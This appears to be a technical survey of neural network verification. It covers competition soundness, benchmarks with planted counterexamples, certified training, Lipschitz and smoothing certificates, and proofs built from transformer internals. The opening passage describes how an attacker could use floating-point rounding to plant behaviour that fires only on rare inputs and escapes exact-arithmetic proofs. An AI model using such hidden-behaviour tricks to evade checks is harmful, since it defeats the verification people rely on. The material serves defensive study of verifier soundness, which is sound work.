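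Trained networks rarely contain constants like this, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But even a tiny error matters if a property barely holds, and an attacker could create a large one on purpose. The difference between x and the output above is always 0 in exact arithmetic but equals x on a 32-bit computer. An attacker could add a multiple of this difference to a network's output without affecting any proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Ordinary tests would probably catch the change, unless the attacker made it act only on rare inputs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that bugs and numerical imprecision can undermine even complete verifiers, and cites earlier research showing that attackers can exploit these weaknesses.

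The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. It can allow for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim that it is floating-point sound when it runs on a CPU, although in 2026 it competed on a machine with a GPU.

To allow for rounding errors, earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions. In the two-unit example, y never exceeds 2 on the square, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, the point x1 = 1.0001, x2 = 0 would count as a counterexample because y is 2.0002 there. Under the stricter 2026 rules, such a point no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the program they use to compute the outputs also rounds, so its result in a borderline case may differ from that of exact arithmetic.

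### False claims of proof

In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the competition's vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. In 2026 the tool ACT made a similar claim, which also goes well beyond what any other tool could confirm.

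*SoundnessBench* tests verifiers on properties known to be false. It picks a random point in the box around an input and trains the network to misclassify that point, while also training it to resist attacks on the rest of the box so that the usual search for adversarial examples will miss the planted one. It keeps the wrong class's lead small, because a large lead would make the point easier to find. It also trains against attacks from several recent rounds at once, since defending against only the newest one tends to undo earlier progress. It discards any planted counterexample that a stronger attack can still find. The 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples, which exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

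The 2026 competition included a version of this benchmark with 60 instances, some of which contain planted counterexamples. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that looks for counterexamples only with a standard attack, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, so branch and bound can find counterexamples that a standard attack misses. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results and α,β-CROWN gave one.

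The organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect results across all 24 benchmarks of the regular track. The tool Agate produced 955 of them, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they can't be used to estimate how often a claimed proof is false.

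A low count is also weak evidence of soundness, as SobolBox shows. It searches for the largest and smallest outputs and reports a property as proved if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs, because the organisers can reject a claimed proof only if they have a valid counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

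A verifier can instead output a proof that a simpler program checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a method for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splitting. The proof is a tree of every split the verifier made. Each leaf is a case with no further splits, and it includes a multiplier for each linear condition that holds there. Multiplying each condition by its multiplier and adding the results must produce an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear conditions have no solution.

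For the property that y is at most 2.5 in the two-unit example, branch and bound needed three cases, so the tree has three leaves:

| Case | Conditions to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | y = 2x1, twice x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

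A counterexample must have y above 2.5, which contradicts the result in every row. The checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility and then does the arithmetic. In the first case it must also confirm the linear upper bound on y, which comes from relaxing a ReLU. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how a proof records such steps as lemmas.

The checker does not need to search, and its arithmetic is more stable because it avoids division. If numerical errors led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The check can also fail when the property is true but the multipliers are slightly wrong. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* suggests passing the leaf that failed to a slower solver with exact arithmetic and inserting that solver's proof into the tree.

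Users then have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. This is an improvement because a checker is small enough to prove correct, whereas a mature verifier is a large program optimised for speed. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) works towards such a checker, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that the first certified one now exists. Cordeiro and colleagues add that people can write the same checking algorithm in several programming languages and choose between precision and speed. But a correct checker does not make the property more meaningful or show that the network behaves the same way with rounded arithmetic.

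The proofs can be very large. The verifier Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network to prove one of the ACAS Xu properties, which gives a proof tree with about as many leaves. If each leaf stored an 8-byte multiplier for each of the network's 305 weighted sums, the proof would take up roughly 90 megabytes, not counting lemmas. Some true properties probably have no short proof, so even checking a proof of them would take impractically long.

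*SoundnessBench* points out that each proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier, so it cannot test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues cite further work from 2025 and 2026 on generating proofs, and name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

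## Training networks so that they can be verified

Certified training makes networks easier to verify. It adjusts the weights so that the network fits its training examples and so that simple bounds on its output are tight. The Relusplitter benchmark instead rewrites networks to make them harder to verify.

### Why ordinary training leaves loose bounds

The ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training examples, so it doesn't directly penalize pre-activations close to zero or large weights that cancel each other out. But a pre-activation close to zero makes the unit unstable under small changes to the input, and large weights widen the bounds.

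Interval bounds are affected most, because they widen from layer to layer. If every unit has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, each layer can widen the interval tenfold. Six such layers turn a change of 2/255 in each input into a range of nearly 8,000 in either direction, unless ReLUs cut off part of the interval.

Weights that cancel can loosen interval bounds, as the two-unit example network shows. Around (0.5, 0.25) both units are on and y = 2x1. If each input can move by 0.1, y stays between 0.8 and 1.2, but interval bounds give 0.6 to 1.4. The excess comes from x2, whose weights of 1 and −1 cancel in y but not in the interval calculation. Shrinking these weights to 0.5 and −0.5 would leave y unchanged in this region and narrow the interval to 0.7 to 1.3. The ordinary loss at this example is the same for both versions.

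### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training computes the loss from bounds on the network's outputs instead of the outputs themselves. For a classifier, these are bounds on the margin, which is the score of the right class minus that of another class. Interval bounds are built from multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, so backpropagation can compute how each weight affects the bounds.

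Suppose that y is the score for "high", the score for "low" is always 0.7, and the right answer at (0.5, 0.25) is "high". With two classes and a margin m, a standard loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)):

| Value of y used | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| at the example, 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| at the worst allowed input, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| lower interval bound, 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.74 |

The network is robust here, but interval bounds cannot prove it. Setting both weights on x2 to zero would raise the interval margin to 0.1 and complete the proof. However, the network would then compute 2·ReLU(x1) everywhere, and its output at (0, 1) would fall from 1 to 0. If that point should also be "high", the change would cause an error there.

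*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) traces how these methods developed. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced interval-bound training, combined the ordinary loss with the interval loss and gradually shifted emphasis from the first to the second. They also increased the allowed change to the input from zero over hundreds of passes through the data, because training was otherwise unstable. Shi and colleagues later shortened this schedule, partly by starting with smaller random weights so that the intervals did not grow too wide. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output.

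Adversarial training instead searches for a harmful input with an attack and trains on whatever it finds. An attack can miss the worst input, so its loss is at most the true worst-case loss, while the interval loss is at least that. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) blends the two in a method called MTL-IBP:

loss = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver

Here L_adv is the loss at the attacked input and L_ver is the loss computed from interval bounds. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training. If the attack finds the worst input in the example above, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. A similar method, SABR, propagates intervals from a smaller box around the attacked input. Neither method's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case, but this is acceptable during training because a sound verifier checks the finished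 network.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP for the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs, has 200. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by the amount shown. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

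| Data and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

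The 2,994 timeouts make it unclear which CIFAR-10 network is more robust at 2/255. If every unfinished property were true, certified accuracy would rise to 72.6 percent for the standard network and 74.6 percent for the wide one, reversing their order. At 8/255, the standard network's certified accuracy could rise to only 36.8 percent, so about 20 percent of the test images are classified correctly but have a counterexample, and a better verifier could not certify them.

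The benchmark consists of 60 of the 60,000 tasks, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. The baseline tool SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

Branch and bound matters most when the allowed change is small. Kaulen and colleagues compile published results for the original MTL-IBP networks. With an allowed change of 2/255, linear bounds alone certify 51.35 percent of images, while a complete verifier certifies 63.24 percent. At 8/255, the figures are 34.64 and 35.44 percent.

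Networks trained in the ordinary way are far more accurate on unaltered images, and 57 percent is very low for CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks trained only on that dataset commonly reach about 95 percent. In 2020 a vision transformer reached 99.5 percent, though that comparison is uneven because the network was much larger and had been pretrained on many other images.

Published results for certified training may also be too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by test set results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images instead, the combinations of standard and certified accuracy were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost throughout at 8/255.

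### Why looser bounds can train better

Networks trained with interval bounds have often had higher certified accuracy than those trained with zonotopes or CROWN, even though these two methods usually give tighter bounds on a fixed network and so can prove more about it.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to two properties that make the tighter bounds hard to optimise. The first is discontinuity. For a unit whose pre-activation lies between −1 and u, CROWN's usual rule sets the slope of the lower line to 0 if u is just below 1 and to 1 if u is just above it. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the lower bound on the activation jump from 0 to −1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The second is sensitivity, which means that small changes in the weights change the bound a lot. Zonotope bounds are continuous, but in an experiment on MNIST they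 became highly sensitive early in training.

Training also changes how loose the interval bounds are. In the example above, the intervals are twice as wide as necessary at first, but exact once the weights on x2 are zero. Comparing relaxations on an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence of how tight each will be on a network trained using that relaxation.

More careful tuning weakens the paradox. Kaulen and colleagues searched over all the main settings for each method. They report two results for each method and allowed change on CIFAR-10, and this table gives the one with the higher certified accuracy:

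| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

With an allowed change of 2/255, CROWN-IBP clearly beats pure interval training on both measures. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is slightly lower than that of pure interval training, and its best settings phase out the linear bounds almost completely by the end of training. So looser bounds are not always better for training, and their advantage seems to depend on the size of the allowed change.

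### What interval bounds can and cannot prove

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that ReLU networks with tight interval bounds can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region. For any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function to within that tolerance, and interval bounds on the network match the function's true range on every box to within the same tolerance. If tight bounds were possible only for very simple functions, interval training would have to sacrifice accuracy.

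The two-unit example shows how extra layers can help. Over the square of inputs between −1 and 1, intervals only prove that y is at most 4. Now add a layer that computes

2 − ReLU(2 − y)

The new output, 2 − ReLU(2 − y), equals y whenever y is at most 2. This is always true on the square, so the network computes the same function there. When interval analysis bounds y between 0 and 4, it bounds 2 − y between −2 and 2 and the ReLU between 0 and 2. The new output is then also bounded between 0 and 2, which is its exact range. But building the added layer requires knowing the true maximum in advance. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues later showed that constructing such networks is computationally hard in general.

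Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification for those points that intervals cannot prove. This is compatible with the approximation theorem because the specification here is chosen after the network, whereas the approximation theorem constructs a network for a given function and tolerance. The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there are finite sets of points, separated by a distance of 2, for which intervals cannot prove robust classification at that radius for any such network. Interval proofs can therefore require more than one hidden layer. Neither theorem establishes whether gradient descent will find a suitable network.

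### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to build a network whose output can never change too quickly. Let F(x) be the list of class scores. F has Lipschitz constant at most L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

where the bars denote Euclidean length. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this yields a certificate. The predicted class cannot change as long as the input moves by no more than

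(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L)

The √2 appears because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the distance the list of scores moves. If a single score is compared with a threshold, the safe distance is the score's distance from the threshold divided by L.

The constant for a whole network is at most the product of the constants for its layers. In the two-unit example, the first layer stretches distances by √2, the ReLUs never stretch them, and the output layer stretches them by at most another √2, so L is at most 2. Suppose the network answers "high" when y exceeds 1. At (0.8, 0), y is 1.6 and the certified distance is 0.6/2 = 0.3, exactly the distance to the boundary at x1 = 0.5. At (0, 0.6), y is 0.6 and the certified distance is 0.4/2 = 0.2, but the nearest "high" inputs are 0.28 away because the network is less steep there than its constant allows.

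In an ordinary deep network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually so large that the certificates based on it are useless. Researchers therefore design each layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce large margins. Certifying an input then takes only one run of the network, even after deployment. Standard attention does not fit this approach because its Lipschitz constant has no straightforward bound.

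Networks can also easily lose accuracy by shrinking signals more than necessary. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve every length. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train such matrices by multiplying them by small rotations, because adding a gradient step would destroy their orthogonality. The rotations are approximate, so the procedure restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the data. In place of convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some activations to neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues prove that, apart from changes of sign, shifts are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances.

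| Data | Parameters | Euclidean radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic images | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These were the best results for Lipschitz-bounded networks in the paper's comparisons, but they measure a different property from the per-pixel results above. A radius of 0.14 (36/255) limits the total size of the change, so a single colour value could change by up to 0.14 if all the others stayed fixed. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a total of 0.43. At a radius of 0.42, the network with 512 million parameters has 55.8 percent certified accuracy. This suggests it would certify somewhat fewer images at 2/255 per pixel than the best MTL-IBP networks,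 even with the synthetic training images.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes few assumptions about the network. It takes any base classifier and defines a new, smoothed classifier, whose answer is the class that the base classifier would choose most often if random Gaussian noise were added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within a Euclidean distance of

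R = σ·Φ^(−1)(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p, which must exceed 1/2, is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class. Φ^(−1)(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16.

Moving the input by r also moves the cloud of noisy inputs by r. The most common class loses the most probability if the base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that movement. In this worst case, the class's probability falls to Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − r/σ), which reaches 1/2 when r equals R.

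Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Suppose that σ is 0.5, every sample gets the same class, and the user accepts a 0.1 percent risk of overestimating p:

| Samples | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

If only 90 percent of the samples agree, drawing more will not certify a radius much above 0.64. The guarantee is statistical, because at that level of risk up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be expected to rely on an overestimate of p. It also does not cover the base classifier, which may have an adversarial example right next to the input, so the user has to deploy the smoothed classifier to benefit from it. The smoothed classifier needs many runs of the network to give one answer, and sampling can occasionally make that answer wrong.

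Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Diffusion-denoised smoothing, as *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes it, solves much of this problem by adding noise, removing it with a pretrained diffusion model (the kind of network that generates images), and classifying the result. The classifier can be a strong existing one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses one with 88.6 percent standard accuracy on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues, who introduced the approach in 2022, certified 71 percent accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt reaches only 41.2 percent at the smaller radius of 0.14, but its certificates are deterministic and take much less computation.

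Denoising introduces errors of its own. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike its training data. The paper trains the classifier to tolerate these errors and reports new best results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Diffusion-based methods also require a lot of computation, since certifying a single ImageNet image can involve 10,000 noisy copies. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) proposes a model that outperforms classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need.

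### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Some loss of accuracy would be unavoidable if images of different classes were so similar that their allowed changes overlapped, but this does not seem to be the case for CIFAR-10. In 2020, Yang and colleagues found that its images from different classes always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one colour value, so changes of 8/255, or about 0.03, to both images cannot make them identical. A function that classifies all of these images correctly and robustly therefore exists, and by the approximation theorem some network could compute it closely enough for the network's robustness to be proved using intervals. This doesn't establish that training can find such a network, or that the network would classify new images well.

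In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues used adversarial training to produce a CIFAR-10 network with about 94 percent standard accuracy that withstood a strong set of attacks at 8/255 on about 74 percent of test images, compared with 57 and 35 percent for certified training. Attacks can miss counterexamples, so the 74 percent may overstate the network's robustness. The network was also much larger than the certified ones and trained on synthetic images as well. But standard accuracy can be measured directly, and the result shows that a network can resist known attacks on most images while losing much less accuracy than certified networks do.

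Results have also improved without any new theory. Kaulen and colleagues tuned SABR better on TinyImageNet, raising its standard accuracy from 28.85 to 40.61 percent and its certified accuracy from 20.46 to 28.86 percent. In an experiment on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, and its standard accuracy rose from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and its certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. But doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve certified accuracy.

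The strongest evidence of a limit is the lack of progress at 8/255. With equal tuning, the original interval method and its successors all certify about 35 percent of CIFAR-10 images. Better proofs alone would not raise this much, since an attack reduced the accuracy of one MTL-IBP network to 38 percent, the most that any proof could certify for that network. But all four methods rely on interval bounds, so the limit may come from interval training rather than apply to all certified networks. Perfect robustness at 8/255 may be impossible for any training method. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even people would classify only about 90 percent of attacked images correctly, because some changes of this size make the original label wrong.

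On CIFAR-10, most of the lost accuracy appears to come from current methods. It is still unknown whether a network could match the accuracy of the best adversarially trained ones and also be practical to verify. Among the 2026 networks at 2/255, the wider one was more accurate on unaltered images, but α,β-CROWN left more than twice as many of the wider network's properties unsettled.

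## Proving things about transformers through their internal features

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound the values in each layer of a network and split the problem into cases, but they don't use any explanation of what that particular network has learned to do. Such an explanation could make a proof much shorter. For example, we can prove that a program returns the largest number in a list without trying every list, by showing that it looks at each number once and always keeps the largest so far.

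Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover steps like these from a trained network's weights and features. If an explanation is correct, each step can be stated as a small claim about the weights, and a proof can combine these claims instead of checking every input.

### Compact proofs for finding the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to use the internal features of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers output the largest of K numbers, and each has a single attention step and no ReLU layer. In the main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, which got 99.92 percent of all inputs right on average. Unlike local robustness,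 a bound on accuracy covers the whole input space, but it allows some errors.

The models find the maximum by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. An attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by one, so softmax gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. In the sequence 10, 48, 50, 3, the 50 gets about 92 percent of the attention and the 48 gets nearly all the rest. Sequences such as 50, 49, 49, 49 are harder, because the 50 gets only about 53 percent. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01 percent of sequences.

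Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to any model of this type, never returns a number above the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input, which takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations.

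A much shorter proof uses the structure of attention. Take the sequence 10, 48, 50, 3 and some wrong answer c. The model prefers 50 to c if the difference between their output scores is positive. Multiplied by the softmax denominator, and ignoring the order of the sequence, this difference is a sum with one term per number. Let g(10) and g(48) be the terms for 10 and 48, and let r be the sum of the other two. Then

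r + g(10) + g(48)

is the average of r + 2g(10) and r + 2g(48), which are the sums for the sequences 10, 10, 50, 3 and 48, 48, 50, 3. If the model gets both of those right, it also gets the mixed sequence right. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each. This takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and still proves an accuracy of 95.3 percent on average.

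Even shorter proofs avoid looping over all triples of numbers. They bound parts of the calculation separately, which can lose a lot of precision. Suppose we want the minimum of y + (z − y), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The two parts have minimums of 0 and −10.1, so bounding them separately gives −10.1, although the true minimum is −0.1. The average of the second part over z is −y. If we first move this average into the first part, the parts become 0 and z, and the bound is exact. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick.

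Other strategies rely on the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the number attended to. The matrix of attention scores is then close to rank one, which means that a single row pattern, suitably scaled, nearly reproduces every row. A proof can keep this main component and bound the rest. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
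| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| No loop over triples | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Also with low-rank attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Also with a low-rank direct path from input to output | 2^21 | 61.0% |

The low-rank versions save nothing at this size. The 102 strategies are brute force, the proof over triples, and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues also checked the approach on 604 more models with other values of K.

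Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and usually gave weaker bounds. Under the same low-rank proof strategy, models whose attention matrix was closer to rank one tended to get tighter bounds. The tightness of a bound can therefore measure how well an explanation fits a model. This is a stricter test than checking examples, because the proof has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

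### Small errors that add up

The shortest proofs fail because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The matrix of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Replacing each of these with its main component leaves a small remainder, and in the real model the remainders mostly cancel. A proof that uses only their sizes has to assume the worst case, in which they add up. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the accuracy bound worthless.

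If 10,000 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1. If nothing is known about the signs, a proof has to allow for a sum of 100. A tighter bound requires a reason why the errors cancel. Multiplying out the matrices would prove that they do, but the proof was supposed to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, understandable reason exists. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, but these would not be proofs.

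Real language models also have many layers and ReLU-like units, and their tasks are far less clearly defined. Gross and colleagues add that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the models, and that they could not significantly shorten the part of the proofs about copying.

### Modular addition and group operations

Later work studied networks with ReLU layers that learn modular addition, which is adding a and b on a clock with P hours. Researchers had already explained most of a transformer that does this, but according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), they had either treated the ReLU layer as a black box or listed its outputs for every input, which isn't feasible for larger problems. The paper describes this layer as computing a numerical integral and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

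An idealised network from *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows how a sum over ReLU units can add numbers. Each unit computes

ReLU(cos(2πwa/P + φ1) + cos(2πwb/P + φ2))

and contributes to the score for answer c with the weight cos(2πwc/P + φ1 + φ2). The phases φ1 and φ2 are random and differ between units. Averaging over all phases gives

(4/(3π²))·cos(2πw(c − a − b)/P)

which is largest when c is the right answer. Without the ReLU, the average would be zero for every answer. A finite layer only approximates this average, but the paper proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves similar results for networks built from cosine or square waves.

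These theorems concern networks with ideal weights. A proof that applies them to a trained network would also have to bound the effect of every difference between the trained weights and the ideal ones, and structureless errors can reappear in those differences.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, designed and ran compact proofs for a broader family of tasks, in which a network learns to combine elements of a group. A group is a set of elements that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of reordering five objects. Modular addition is a simple example. Each task has an exactly defined right answer, which makes these tasks good tests of an explanation but unlike most uses of a language model.

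### Certified statements about attention heads

Researchers have proved narrower claims about parts of language models. A transformer layer usually runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel. Researchers often infer a head's role from where it attends on individual inputs, but the pattern might change if an input changed slightly.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to certify such observations for every input in a small neighbourhood. They let each number in the token representations change by up to ε and ask whether a head's most attended token stays the same. They also bound the share of attention that goes to chosen tokens and how spread out the attention is.

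Their method extends zonotopes, which write values as affine expressions in shared noise terms. An attention score multiplies such expressions together, so it becomes quadratic, and Zhang and colleagues keep it in that form. Suppose a head prefers token A to token B, and B's score minus A's score is

−1 + 0.3e1 + 0.2e1² + 0.4e1e2

with e1 and e2 between −1 and 1. Taking the largest value of each term gives −0.1, so A always stays ahead.

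They also use the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose interval bounds put the first of three weights between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the second weight to equal the first. But the lower limits add up to one, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

They applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The table shows how often each method could certify the most attended token. The "No attack" column gives the share of cases in which a search for counterexamples found none:

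| Model and layer | ε | New method | No attack | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% |

The new method is almost as good as it could be at layer 0, but it falls well short at layer 1. It also took about 2,700 seconds per input on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The results beyond layer 0 are weaker than strict proofs because they depend on an error that Zhang and colleagues estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests. They also give a fully sound formula for this error, but it produces looser bounds.

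One experiment tested two layer-0 heads that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated tokens. Across 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head's attention was certifiably stable in every sentence at ε = 0.0005, while the other's was certifiably stable in only one sentence. Examining single inputs had put both heads in the same category. However, changes of this size are much smaller than replacing a word. Even an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is, by the experiment's calibration, only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token.

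An attention head can be stable without being important. In a toy transformer that had to track a repeated token, the head with more stable attention contributed little, while the other head's attention shifted with the input. Keeping the responsive head made the model more robust than keeping the stable one.

### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. To test one, researchers usually fix the activations of everything outside it and check whether the outputs still match the full network's on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead require a match to within a tolerance δ for every input in a continuous region.

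The two-unit example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows why the region matters. If each input can move by up to 0.1 from (0, 0.6), the second unit is always off, so a circuit that keeps only the first unit and fixes the second at zero matches the network exactly throughout that region. At (0.5, 0.25), fixing the second unit at 0.25 also gives an exact match. But if each input can move by up to 0.1 from there, the second unit's true activation ranges from 0.05 to 0.45, so the circuit can be off by up to 0.2, an error that a test at the single point would miss.

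To check a region of inputs, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network with shared inputs. A standard verifier, α,β-CROWN in their experiments, then bounds the difference between the two outputs. A variant lets the activations outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the region can produce, instead of fixing them at arbitrary values.

People prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "smallest" can be defined in different ways. Suppose a circuit still works after two of its parts are removed together, but fails if either is removed alone. A search that removes one part at a time will miss the smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues define four levels of minimality, from circuits with at least one indispensable part to the smallest faithful circuit. Removing parts one at a time until every remaining part is needed may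 take a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of components in the network, and with verification each check is a proof attempt.

They report much stronger robustness guarantees than standard circuit discovery gives, and find that circuits found by sampling can become unfaithful after even tiny changes to the input. Their experiments use vision models common in verification research, not large language models.

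### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changes the transformer to make its circuits easier to verify. The first experiments use a model with about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and the right closing bracket. Each task has 128 inputs. For both circuits, a solver proved that

- the circuit makes the same choice as a simple reference program on every input;
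- irrelevant changes to the input don't affect the choice;
- every connection in the circuit is necessary for at least one input;
- no change of up to 0.01 in each of the final activations alters the choice.

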